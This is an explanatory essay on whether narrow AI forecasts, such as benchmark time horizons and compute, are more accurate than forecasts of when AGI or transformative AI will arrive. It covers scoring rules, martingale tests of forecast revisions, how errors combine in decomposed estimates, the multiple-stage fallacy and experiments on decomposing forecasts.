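# Do narrow AI forecasts outperform forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive?

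## The two kinds of forecast and how each can be scored

Some AI forecasts predict a quantity that anyone can look up a year or two later, such as the best score on a standard test, the cost of training a system, or the revenue of the company that sells it. Others predict the year by which machines will match or surpass people at nearly everything. The same people often make both kinds. Dates for human-level AI get most of the public attention, but nearly all of the checkable record concerns such quantities. How much one can infer about the dates from that record depends on what each forecast claims and how it can be scored.

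### Narrow, aggregate and composed forecasts

A narrow forecast concerns one specific quantity or event, and comes with a date and a rule for deciding the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) contains a typical example. Through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. In April and May 2026 it asked them to predict the time horizon of the best AI model at the end of the year. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, here 80%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. The best model's time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of December. The evaluation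 group METR publishes the measurements, so the outcome should be hard to dispute.

An aggregate forecast is a single judgment about the date or probability of AI reaching a general level. The same panel made one in the same survey. The median expert gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist before 2100 and, if it did, a median year of 2050. An expert who gave both answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40% (half of 80%), so their unconditional even-odds date would be later than 2050. For this question, the organisers would count AGI as existing once more than half of the panel agreed that it did.

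A composed forecast is an aggregate forecast calculated from separate estimates of its parts. One of the best known is maintained by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes how the group's model estimates when the "Automated Coder" will arrive, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters estimate what time horizon such a system would need. From that they work out how much effective compute (training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms) it would take, and then when a company will have that much. In August 2026 they added two other ways to estimate the same quantity, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers.

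Because the model's parts are explicit, readers can see what moves the date. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo shortened the estimated doubling time of the horizon from 5.5 months to 4 and cut the required horizon from three years of human work to one. If the horizon grows exponentially at the new rate, cutting the requirement to a third removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months. Together with new data, these changes moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028. The published dates also reflect the forecasters' judgment. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, in January 2026 Eli Lifland placed the Automated Coder about 1.5 years later than the model's estimate, and a more general milestone 1.5 years earlier, because of factors the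 model leaves out.

### HLMI, AGI and transformative AI are different events

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the term most researcher surveys use, and it has had at least three meanings. In Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), it meant a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical human. One expert asked what a typical human was, and Müller and Bostrom later wished they had defined "most". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) required machines to do all tasks better and at lower cost than human workers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gave some respondents an intermediate definition, in which the H stood for "human-level" and machines collectively had to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. HLMI now has the most demanding of these meanings unless a forecaster says otherwise.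 *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

AGI has no standard definition. LEAP's requires a system that is on sale, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs at most five times as much as that professional. Unlike HLMI, it requires the system to be on sale but does not require robotics, so a system could meet either definition without meeting the other. The AI Futures Project uses "top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires only the cognitive versatility and proficiency of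 a well-educated adult, and scores models by human psychometric tests, with GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) still reported a lack of clarity about how to measure general intelligence.

Transformative AI (TAI) is defined by its effects, as AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. Some studies set the threshold at a year of world economic growth above 15%. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate three stages: a capability exists somewhere, companies deploy it widely, and society measurably changes. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right.

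Differences in wording that ought not to matter shift the answers by decades. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about HLMI and others about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, or nearly every one. Yet the aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation by 2116. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap and thought much of it might be a framing effect. Anyone who later scores "the researchers' forecast" will have to choose which of these two forecasts to use.

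### Brier scores, coverage and mechanical baselines

The usual score for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability given and the outcome:

(p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

A lower Brier score is better. A 10% forecast scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) explains that the rule is "proper", meaning that forecasters do best by reporting their honest probabilities. The paper uses a variant that adds up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome over every possible answer and runs from 0 to 2. A 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5 under this variant, so comparing scores across tournaments requires knowing which version each one used.

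For quantities, forecasters give intervals, and the simplest check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them. About 80% of outcomes should fall inside 80% intervals. Coverage in a small sample is weak evidence of calibration. With ten independent questions, a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals will still contain six or fewer outcomes about one time in eight. AI questions are rarely independent, since one surprising model can make several forecasts wrong at once. Forecasters can also raise their coverage by giving absurdly wide intervals, so coverage has to be judged together with width. For a full probability distribution, the equivalent check is to record the percentile at which each outcome landed. Over many forecasts, these percentiles should spread evenly from 0 to 100. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) treats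 this as a standard test of calibration.

These numbers can show skill only when compared with a baseline. The no-change baseline holds the last value fixed, and the trend baseline continues its recent growth. For LEAP's time-horizon question, the no-change baseline gives 1.5 hours at the end of 2026. A trend that doubles every 5.5 months gives about 4.3 hours, and one that doubles every four months gives about 6.4. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, above the no-change value but below both trend values. Within three weeks, METR's published measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model ruled out the no-change value.

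A forecast of no change can score misleadingly well on rare events. Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* gives the example of a world with a 2% yearly chance of a pandemic. Forecasters who say 0% will have the better record until the pandemic comes, which on average takes decades. Even then, their Brier scores will barely differ from those of forecasters who said 2%. Over fifty years with one pandemic, the forecaster who said 0% averages 0.0200 and the one who correctly said 2% averages 0.0196. The arrival of transformative AI is a similar event, except that it happens only once.

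### Why the raw comparison is unfair

If a group averages 0.10 on narrow AI questions and its aggregate forecasts average 0.20 once they resolve, the group may well be no better at narrow questions, because scores also depend on how often the events happen. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that a forecaster who knows only the base rate b of a type of event, and always answers b, can expect a score of b(1 − b). That is 0.25 for coin-toss questions and 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time, so the forecaster scores about five times better on the second type with no extra skill.

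Forecasters who choose their own questions can improve their average score by skipping uncertain ones. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that someone with an average Brier score of 0.09 should skip every question whose true probability lies between 10% and 90%, even when they know that probability exactly, because answering would worsen their average. The choice of questions can affect scores substantially. In *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026), which compares seven language models as forecasters, differences between questions accounted for 85.2% of the variation in Brier scores, and differences between models accounted for 0.5%. Seven models are too few to estimate the second figure precisely, and they may resemble one another more than people do.

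Scores can be adjusted for differences in question difficulty. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) compares each forecaster only with others on the same question. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a version that ForecastBench, a public leaderboard, has used. It estimates each question's difficulty from everyone's results, subtracts that from the scores, and rescales them so that a constant forecast of 50% still scores 0.25. All such corrections need known outcomes, but as Sarma and colleagues point out, AGI is a one-time event that has not occurred, so nobody can grade forecasters on it.

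The two kinds of forecast also differ in horizon, since most narrow AI questions close within a year or two and most aggregate ones run for decades. Some narrow questions look further ahead. The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* forecast the score on a hard programming benchmark for both 2026 and the end of 2030. Questions like the second could separate the effect of narrowness from the effect of a short wait, but few of them have come due. Question writers also favour quantities that somebody already measures, which tend to have a smooth history to extrapolate. Forecasters can also learn from questions that resolve quickly, and Sempere notes that questions many years out offer almost no such practice.

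Some aggregate forecasts cannot be scored even once we know what happened, because they don't define what they predict. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual industry review, predicts that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed frontier model, which is specific enough to score. The same list also includes an undefined entry, "AGI 2027."

### Testing a forecast before it resolves

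An aggregate forecast usually gives probabilities for several dates, some of which pass early. Grace and colleagues' respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027. If 2027 passes without it, that forecast scores 0.01, and a sceptic's 1% would score 0.0001. Both scores are excellent, and that outcome favours the sceptic by odds of only 0.99 to 0.90. Bolder forecasts can provide stronger evidence. In February 2024, Kokotajlo gave AGI about a 50% chance of arriving within roughly three years. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way, but we can still compare it with a rival's 10%. If the date passes without AGI, the evidence favours the rival by 1.8 to 1, and if AGI arrives, it favours Kokotajlo by 5 to 1.

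This test needs a stated probability. A modal year (the most likely year) cannot be scored on its own, because its probability could be 15% or 60%. When newspapers reported that the AI Futures Project had pushed back its dates, several compared an old modal year with a new median, and so overstated the change. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recommends reporting two points of the distribution instead of one median year, and derives from the 2023 researcher survey a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Companies are often vaguer. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* found it unclear what probability Anthropic attached to its prediction, and warned that the prediction could be resolved late if the most capable systems stay inside the company.

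Parts of a composed forecast can be scored long before the whole. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from a METR report that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November 2026. If the inference is right, that part of the forecast gets a Brier score worse than 0.92.

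The other partial test is whether a forecaster's revisions are predictable. A forecaster who expects to give AGI a higher probability next month should raise the number now. So a calibrated forecaster's next revision should average zero given what they already know, and past revisions should not predict it. Mathematicians call such a sequence of forecasts a martingale, and *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (2021) treats it as the gold standard for how forecasts should change. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* builds on the work of the economist William Nordhaus, who called the corresponding property of point forecasts weak efficiency. A long run of revisions in one direction is therefore a sign of bias, and researchers can look for it without waiting for AGI.

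AI timeline forecasts have had such runs. Sarma and colleagues report that the median on the forecasting platform Metaculus went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Lifland's median for AGI was 2060 in 2021, then moved earlier five times in a row, to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and, in April 2025, 2031. By November it was back at 2035. Kokotajlo's went from 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022. By January 2026 it had drifted to the end of 2030, but revisions later that year made it earlier again. Some of the oldest figures are reconstructions from answers to other questions.

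A run of revisions in the same direction is weaker evidence against any one forecaster than it looks. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, five in a row would agree one time in sixteen. A martingale does not require equal odds, because many small steps one way can balance a rare large step the other way. Two forecasters who read the same news also do not provide two independent tests. Strictly, the martingale rule applies to probabilities and averages, and a median year can drift without any error. However, runs towards earlier dates are harder to excuse than runs towards later ones, because each year that passes without AGI rules out some early dates, so a calibrated forecaster's expected date should on average move later.

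A related test detects forecasters who change their probabilities too much or too little. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) uses the result that, for a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty is p(1 − p). A single jump from 50% to 90% gives movement of 0.16 and reduces uncertainty by 0.16. Four steps of ten points give the same reduction but movement of only 0.04, which suggests that the forecaster updated too slowly. Going from 50% to 60% and back gives movement of 0.02 and no reduction, which suggests overreaction. One person's history proves little, since the equality holds only on average, but the test works on collections of forecasts, even before they resolve. It also helps make precise the complaint in Tadepalli's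 *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that people moved their dates too quickly after METR's report. Tadepalli's reason is that the report covered the automation of AI research but not whether automated research would lead to superhuman ability elsewhere.

### Four separate claims

The claim that narrow forecasts outperform aggregate ones could mean four things: narrow forecasts score better, composed forecasts beat direct ones, skill on narrow questions carries over to aggregate ones, or narrow forecasts are more useful for decisions. Any of these could be true while the others are false.

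Narrow forecasts may well score better than forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, but the only fair test would give the same people both kinds of question at the same time horizon and correct for difficulty. Narrow forecasts already have a track record, but until the arrival forecasts resolve, they can be checked only by a handful of partial tests.

Whether composed forecasts beat direct ones depends largely on whether the errors in the parts cancel out or share a cause. This is a question about forecasting method, so researchers can study it using quantities unrelated to AI whose values are already known.

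People often assume, usually without saying so, that skill at narrow forecasts carries over to long-range ones, and they rely on this claim more than any other. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* makes the claim openly. Its forecasters had been about right on benchmark scores for 2025, which it said would "naively" count in favour of their median of 2030 for human-level AI. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* split the same forecasters by their long-range dates and found that those who expected human-level AI by 2030 had done about as well as those who expected it later, so the 2025 results don't show which group is right. Sempere adds a reason why skill might not transfer: "things will change more slowly than you think" is a good habit for questions that close in six months but possibly a bad one for questions that close in twenty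 years.

An accurate forecast can still be useless. One of Sempere's examples, from a Metaculus tournament, is the number of papers on language processing that researchers will post online by 2030. Forecasts of that number can be scored, but they bear on hardly any decision. Sarma and colleagues make a similar complaint about probabilities in general. Knowing that an event has a 20% chance of happening does not help an official judge whether a given policy would change that chance. They would prefer that planners decide in advance what to do when AI crosses an observable threshold, such as completing multiweek software projects on its own. A narrow forecast of when that will happen would help such planners even if every published date for AGI turned out to be wrong.

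## Theory and experiments on splitting a forecast into parts

Forecasters usually combine the parts of a composed forecast by multiplying them. To estimate how much computation next year's largest training run will use, a forecaster can multiply estimates of the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip, the share of that speed reached in practice, and the length of the run. Each part may be easier to estimate than the total, but each estimate has its own error. The product is more accurate than a direct guess only if those errors are small enough and don't all go in the same direction.

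### How errors combine in a product

On a log scale multiplying becomes adding, so the error in the product, measured in orders of magnitude (OOM), is the sum of the errors in the parts. Suppose there are k parts, each with a typical error (standard deviation) of s, and the errors in any two parts have correlation r. The variance of the sum then has k terms of s², one for each part, and k(k − 1) terms of rs², one for each ordered pair of parts. The square root gives the typical error of the whole:

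total error = s × √(k + k(k − 1)r)

Take four parts with an error of 0.3 OOM each, which is a factor of two.

| Correlation r | Error of the product (OOM) | As a factor | Outcomes inside an "80%" interval that assumes r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 4 | 80% |
| 0.26 | 0.80 | 6 | 66% |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 9 | 58% |
| 1 | 1.20 | 16 | 48% |

If a direct guess at the same quantity has an error of 0.8 OOM, the split estimate is better only when r is below about 0.26. r could easily exceed that, because someone who believes AI companies are about to spend far more will probably raise their estimates of both the number of chips and the length of the run. More accurate estimates of the parts can make up for the correlation. At r = 0.5, the split estimate is better if each part's error is below 0.25 OOM, and at r = 1, if it is below 0.2 OOM.

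Splitting a forecast can hide an error that the parts share. A forecaster who simulates the parts as independent will report the uncertainty in the top row, whatever the true correlation. If r = 0.5, outcomes will fall outside the 80% intervals about twice as often as they should, as shown in the last column (which assumes bell-shaped errors).

A bias common to all the parts adds up in full. If each of the four is 0.1 OOM too low (about 21%), the product is 0.4 OOM too low (about 60%). MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, give the example of two parts that are each 20% too high, which make the product 44% too high. Measured in OOMs, the product's error grows in proportion to the number of parts if they share a bias, and with the square root of that number if their errors are independent. Even independent errors therefore don't cancel out on average in a product,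 though people often say they do.

Errors in the parts offset each other only if one part tends to be too high when another is too low, or if the calculation divides one part by another and both tend to be wrong in the same direction. For example, if someone estimates the number of families in a country by dividing its population by the average family size, and both figures are 20% too high, the answer is still right.

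Splitting a forecast into parts that are added is safer than splitting it into parts that are multiplied. If a forecaster overestimates a company's revenue in each of four regions by 20%, the total is 20% too high. Multiplying four factors that are each 20% too high gives more than twice the correct value. This is why MacGregor's later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, warns that multiplicative splits are especially sensitive to correlated errors.

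The formula treats all parts as equally uncertain, but in practice one part is often much more uncertain than the rest. If four parts have uncorrelated errors of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 OOM, the total error is 0.72 OOM, and knowing the first three parts perfectly would only reduce it to 0.70. The AI Futures Project's model seems to have a part like this. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, a change of nearly 0.5 OOM.

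Forecasters can combine the two methods. Suppose the direct guess has an error of 0.8 OOM, the split estimate has an error of 0.95 OOM, and the two errors have a correlation of 0.5. The simple average of the two estimates (on the log scale) has an error of about 0.76 OOM, lower than either. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, MacGregor and Lichtenstein tried something similar in 1991, when they had people reconcile estimates of one quantity that they had produced by different methods. People tended to settle somewhere in between.

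### How many independent tests a set of questions contains

Correlation also reduces how much a forecaster's track record can tell us. The average of n scores, each with variance v and correlation r with every other, has a variance of v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent scores has a variance of v/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative:

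effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten questions with r = 0.6 count as about 1.6 independent questions. Adding more questions of the same kind barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 1.67 here. At r = 0.1, ten questions count as about 5.3.

For interval forecasts, correlation between the scores affects how much coverage can vary by luck. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 80% intervals on ten independent questions, the share of outcomes inside them has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. At r = 0.6, the standard error is about 32 points, so it would not be unusual for only half the outcomes to fall inside. Nobody can determine this correlation from the subject matter of the questions. Still, ten benchmark questions that all close in the same December depend on the same few model releases, so a forecaster who does well on them may have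 been right about only one thing. Good results over several years, or on questions with little in common, are much stronger evidence of skill.

### Chains of probabilities and the multiple-stage fallacy

Some forecasts multiply probabilities instead of quantities. The forecaster lists the steps an outcome requires, gives each a probability and multiplies them, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did in 2023 in a ten-step estimate of the chance of AGI. Ten steps at 70% give 2.8%, and ten steps at 85% give 20%. Few people could justify choosing 70% over 85% for a vaguely described future event. The two numbers differ by a factor of only 1.2, but an error of that size in the same direction at all ten steps changes the result by a factor of seven. For the outcome to have even odds, each step needs a probability of about 93%.

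The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, argues that forecasts of this kind are usually too low. His main example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, and so about a 2% chance of winning the nomination. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

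Yudkowsky's most important objection is that each probability has to be conditional on all the earlier steps having succeeded. In a made-up example, a forecaster thinks a problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, each of ten steps has a 95% chance of success, and if it is hard, each has a 45% chance. Beforehand, each step therefore has a 70% chance. Multiplying ten of these gives 2.8%, but the real chance that all ten succeed is 30%, nearly all of it from the case where the problem is easy. Each success is evidence that the problem is easy, so the probability should rise to 79% for the second step, 86% for the third and 95% for the tenth.

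People may fail to follow this rule even if they know it. Yudkowsky suspects that people who imagine a surprising run of successes revise their views much less than they would if they saw it happen. One commenter on the post gave an example from cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival. If most of the early steps go well, there is probably a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry, that would also make the later steps more likely.

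Yudkowsky also faults forecasters for treating steps as necessary when there are ways around them, and for avoiding probabilities near 0% or 100%. The second error lets anyone make an event look unlikely by listing enough steps. People who have read about overconfidence may be especially prone to it, since 90% for a step sounds rash to them. Yet the market's 74% for Trump's last two stages implied something like 90% for one and 80% for the other. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, adds that multi-step arguments may sound more persuasive to readers who know about the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone.

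The multiplication is still valid. If an outcome requires several steps, it cannot be more likely than the least likely of them, so one necessary step with a 5% chance limits the outcome to at most 5%, however strongly the steps are correlated. The correlation determines how far below that limit the outcome's probability falls. If ten steps each have a 70% chance when considered on their own, the chance that all ten happen could be anywhere from 0 to 70%. A sceptic who can point to one unlikely but necessary step therefore has a much stronger argument than one who relies on the number of steps.

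Yudkowsky called a cryonics estimate by the blogger Jeff Kaufman an especially bad case of the fallacy. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that the estimate's probabilities were already conditional on earlier steps succeeding. For example, the chance of the cryonics organisation failing covered only cases in which society had not collapsed first. He saw no other route to revival worth counting, and he had wanted cryonics to work. But he granted that it is hard to imagine earlier successes vividly enough, and that an early version of the estimate had so many "other" categories that they added up to a 75% chance of failure.

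Kaufman cites conversion funnels as a case where the method works. A business estimates the share of people who complete each step towards a purchase and multiplies the shares, which he says does much better than guessing the overall rate. But this case is favourable because the business can measure each rate among people who completed the previous step, so the numbers are conditional from the start, and it can measure them again next month. Nobody has such data for the steps to AGI. A commenter on Kaufman's Facebook post about the dispute, who had forecast for the Good Judgment Project, remembered its top forecasters using the method all the time, though they may have used it on questions with fewer steps and better data. One primary election and one unresolved dispute about cryonics can't show how often the method fails, and Kaufman asked for more examples.

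### How a list of possibilities changes the answer

If a forecaster lists alternative ways an event could happen, the bias usually goes the other way. Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) holds that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. People give "death from an accident" a lower probability than "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident". Psychologists call the longer description "unpacked". Unpacking an event raises its judged probability, and unpacking the alternatives lowers the event's probability.

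Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested this on 59 junior hospital doctors at Stanford, who read about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and on average put 50% on the last. The other half saw a list that also named appendicitis and two other conditions. They put a total of 69% on these three conditions and "none of the above", which together cover the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the short list. Their average for gastroenteritis was 16%, compared with 31% from the doctors who saw the short list.

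The same bias appeared in a task where no diagnosis could be forgotten. In Tel Aviv, 52 expert physicians read about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack, and each judged the probability of one of four outcomes. The average answers were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. Exactly one of these outcomes had to happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but the averages add up to 164%. Each average was also higher than the frequency in the medical literature.

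The excess disappeared when there were only two possibilities. Among 149 medical students in Toronto, those asked for the same patient's chance of surviving the hospital stay said 78% on average, and those asked for the chance of dying said 21%. So the doctors gave too little weight to possibilities that nobody had named, rather than simply inflating whatever the researchers asked about. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend unpacking the alternatives as well, so that people compare possibilities at the same level of detail.

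A forecaster who splits up the arrival of AGI can therefore push the answer either way just by choosing what to list. Listing five routes to AGI will tend to raise its probability, while listing ten requirements will tend to lower it. A longer list can also remind people of something real that they had overlooked, so it isn't always a distortion. But a composed forecast can differ from a direct one simply because of how someone drew up the list, so it makes sense to try listing both routes and requirements before trusting either list.

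### Experiments on estimating quantities

Researchers have tested decomposition mostly on almanac facts, where the right answer is known. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, found hardly any earlier evidence on the method. They gave 151 students at the Wharton business school up to five problems and split each class at random. Half answered each problem directly, and the other half estimated parts of it that the researchers had chosen. To estimate how much Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970, for example, students estimated the population, the average family size, the share of families with a camera, the share of those families with a Polaroid, the number of packs each used, and the share of film that was colour.

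They scored each answer by dividing the larger of the estimate and the truth by the smaller, so a perfect answer scores 1, and answers of 2 and 50 both score 5 if the true value is 10. The split version had a worse median ratio in only one of 13 comparisons and was significantly better in nine. The gains were largest on the hardest problems. For the number of American families, the median answer was within a factor of about 1.4 of the truth with or without splitting. For pounds of tobacco produced, 64% of direct answers were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of split ones.

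The size of the gain was unstable. In three groups of students, the median direct answer on tobacco was off by factors of 103, 18 and 9, and each median came from only about 25 people. The students also used a split that other people had designed. In a small side test, 11 students who made their own splits did somewhat worse than 11 who were given one, though the difference could easily have been due to chance.

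MacGregor and Armstrong suspected that splitting helps only when the quantity is both very uncertain and very large, because people have little feel for numbers in the millions. For example, a misprint in the 1975 paper had turned 66.5 million postcards into 66.5 billion, and later authors repeated the figure without questioning it. When MacGregor and Armstrong reanalysed a 1988 study by MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic, they found the pattern they expected. On six very large and uncertain quantities, splitting reduced the typical error of the group's average estimate from a factor of 99 to a factor of 3. On five ordinary quantities, it raised the error from a factor of 1.8 to a factor of 2.3.

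They then ran a new experiment with 280 people who had answered an advertisement in a student newspaper in Oregon. These people made 1,078 estimates of ten quantities, some directly and some in parts. The table gives the average error as a factor.

| Quantity | Correct answer | Direct | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
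| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| US bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US, square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
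| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting an estimate into parts made it more accurate for five of the six large quantities and less accurate for three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the typical gain on the large ones as about 20-fold, but they got that figure by subtracting one error factor from the other. Dividing them gives a median improvement of about fourfold. Most of the improvement comes from the estimates for the area of the US, car accidents and wheat, and the gains on shoes and trousers were too small to distinguish from chance.

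Splitting failed worst on the question about Argentine immigrants, which fits the formula for combining errors. People disagreed about each part as much as they disagreed about the total when they guessed it directly. Multiplying such parts gives a less certain answer than the direct guess unless the errors offset each other, and the split answers were spread more than twice as widely as the direct guesses on a log scale. One part was the US population, which the median participant got wrong by a factor of two. On the wheat question, the parts were easier to estimate than the whole, and splitting worked.

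Splitting mainly prevented very large errors and didn't produce more close answers. 9.0% of split answers were within 10% of the truth, compared with 10.9% of direct ones. Both groups expected far more of their answers to be that close: 38.9% among participants who guessed directly and 32.6% among those who worked in parts.

In *Divide and conquer?*, Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) found no such benefit. They asked people to give five percentiles of a probability distribution for each of a set of almanac quantities. Some people estimated the quantity directly, some estimated parts chosen by the researchers, and some chose their own parts. Splitting had no significant effect on the accuracy of the medians or on calibration, and it made no difference who chose the parts. But direct estimates tended to be too low, while split estimates tended to be too high. Many true values were above the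 99th percentile of the direct distributions, and many were below the 1st percentile of the split ones.

One would expect this if people overestimated several parts at once and the biases added up. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, Henrion and colleagues gave participants the true US population, and participants rated the parts as easier to estimate than the whole. So people can find the parts easier to estimate without reaching a more accurate answer.

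These experiments bear only loosely on AI forecasts. The training compute of a large model has more than 25 digits, so it counts as extreme by MacGregor and Armstrong's standard of seven or more. But they admit that the standard is arbitrary and depends on the units, and an AI forecaster who works with such numbers every day on a log scale is in a different position from an Oregon student guessing at world wheat production. The largest gains in these studies came among people who had almost no idea of the answer. Specialists have less to gain, and a date for AGI is not a large number. The experiments also used established facts, so they don't capture errors from unforeseen events.

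### Experiments on splitting probabilities

There is a gentler way to split a probability than a chain of steps. The forecaster picks a related event B, estimates the probability of A if B happens and if it doesn't, and weights the two by the probability of B:

P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B)

The combined estimate of A's probability is an average of the two conditional estimates, weighted by the probability of B, so independent errors can partly cancel. Suppose B has a 50% chance, A has a 70% chance with B and a 30% chance without it, and each of the three estimates has an independent error of 10 percentage points. The combined estimate then has an error of about 8 points. But if the conditional probabilities are 95% and 5%, the error rises to about 11 points. B then nearly determines whether A happens, so the forecaster has only replaced one hard question with another.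 Splitting also stops helping in the first example if the two conditional estimates share their errors completely, because the combined error is then just under 11 points.

Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, worked out the general theory by deriving an expression for the random error of a split estimate from the properties of its components and comparing it with the random error of a direct assessment. They studied consistency, and a person who gives the same wrong probability every time has no random error. A split can therefore look better in this kind of analysis without reducing a shared bias. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) studies how many events to use when a forecaster splits the estimate of a quantity by averaging its expected value over several possible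 events.

In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher tested the method on people. In two experiments, graduate business students assessed the answers to 32 general-knowledge questions both directly and by conditioning on a related event. The researchers measured consistency by repeating the questionnaire, and accuracy with a quadratic score from the same family as the Brier score. The conditioned estimates were more consistent and more accurate. This is the best experimental support for splitting a probability, but it concerns a weighted average on questions of fact and doesn't carry over to multiplying the probabilities of ten future steps.

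*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* found very little evidence about such products. It relies on a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who reported that few studies had compared split forecasts with a control group. The successes they found concern time series. Edmundson showed in 1990 that people extrapolated a series better when they estimated its trend, seasonal pattern and random component separately. A 2005 study found that when several special events had disturbed a series at once, people did better if they estimated each event's effect separately. The review also cites a warning by Goodwin and Wright that splitting can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole or if the extra judgments tire people out.

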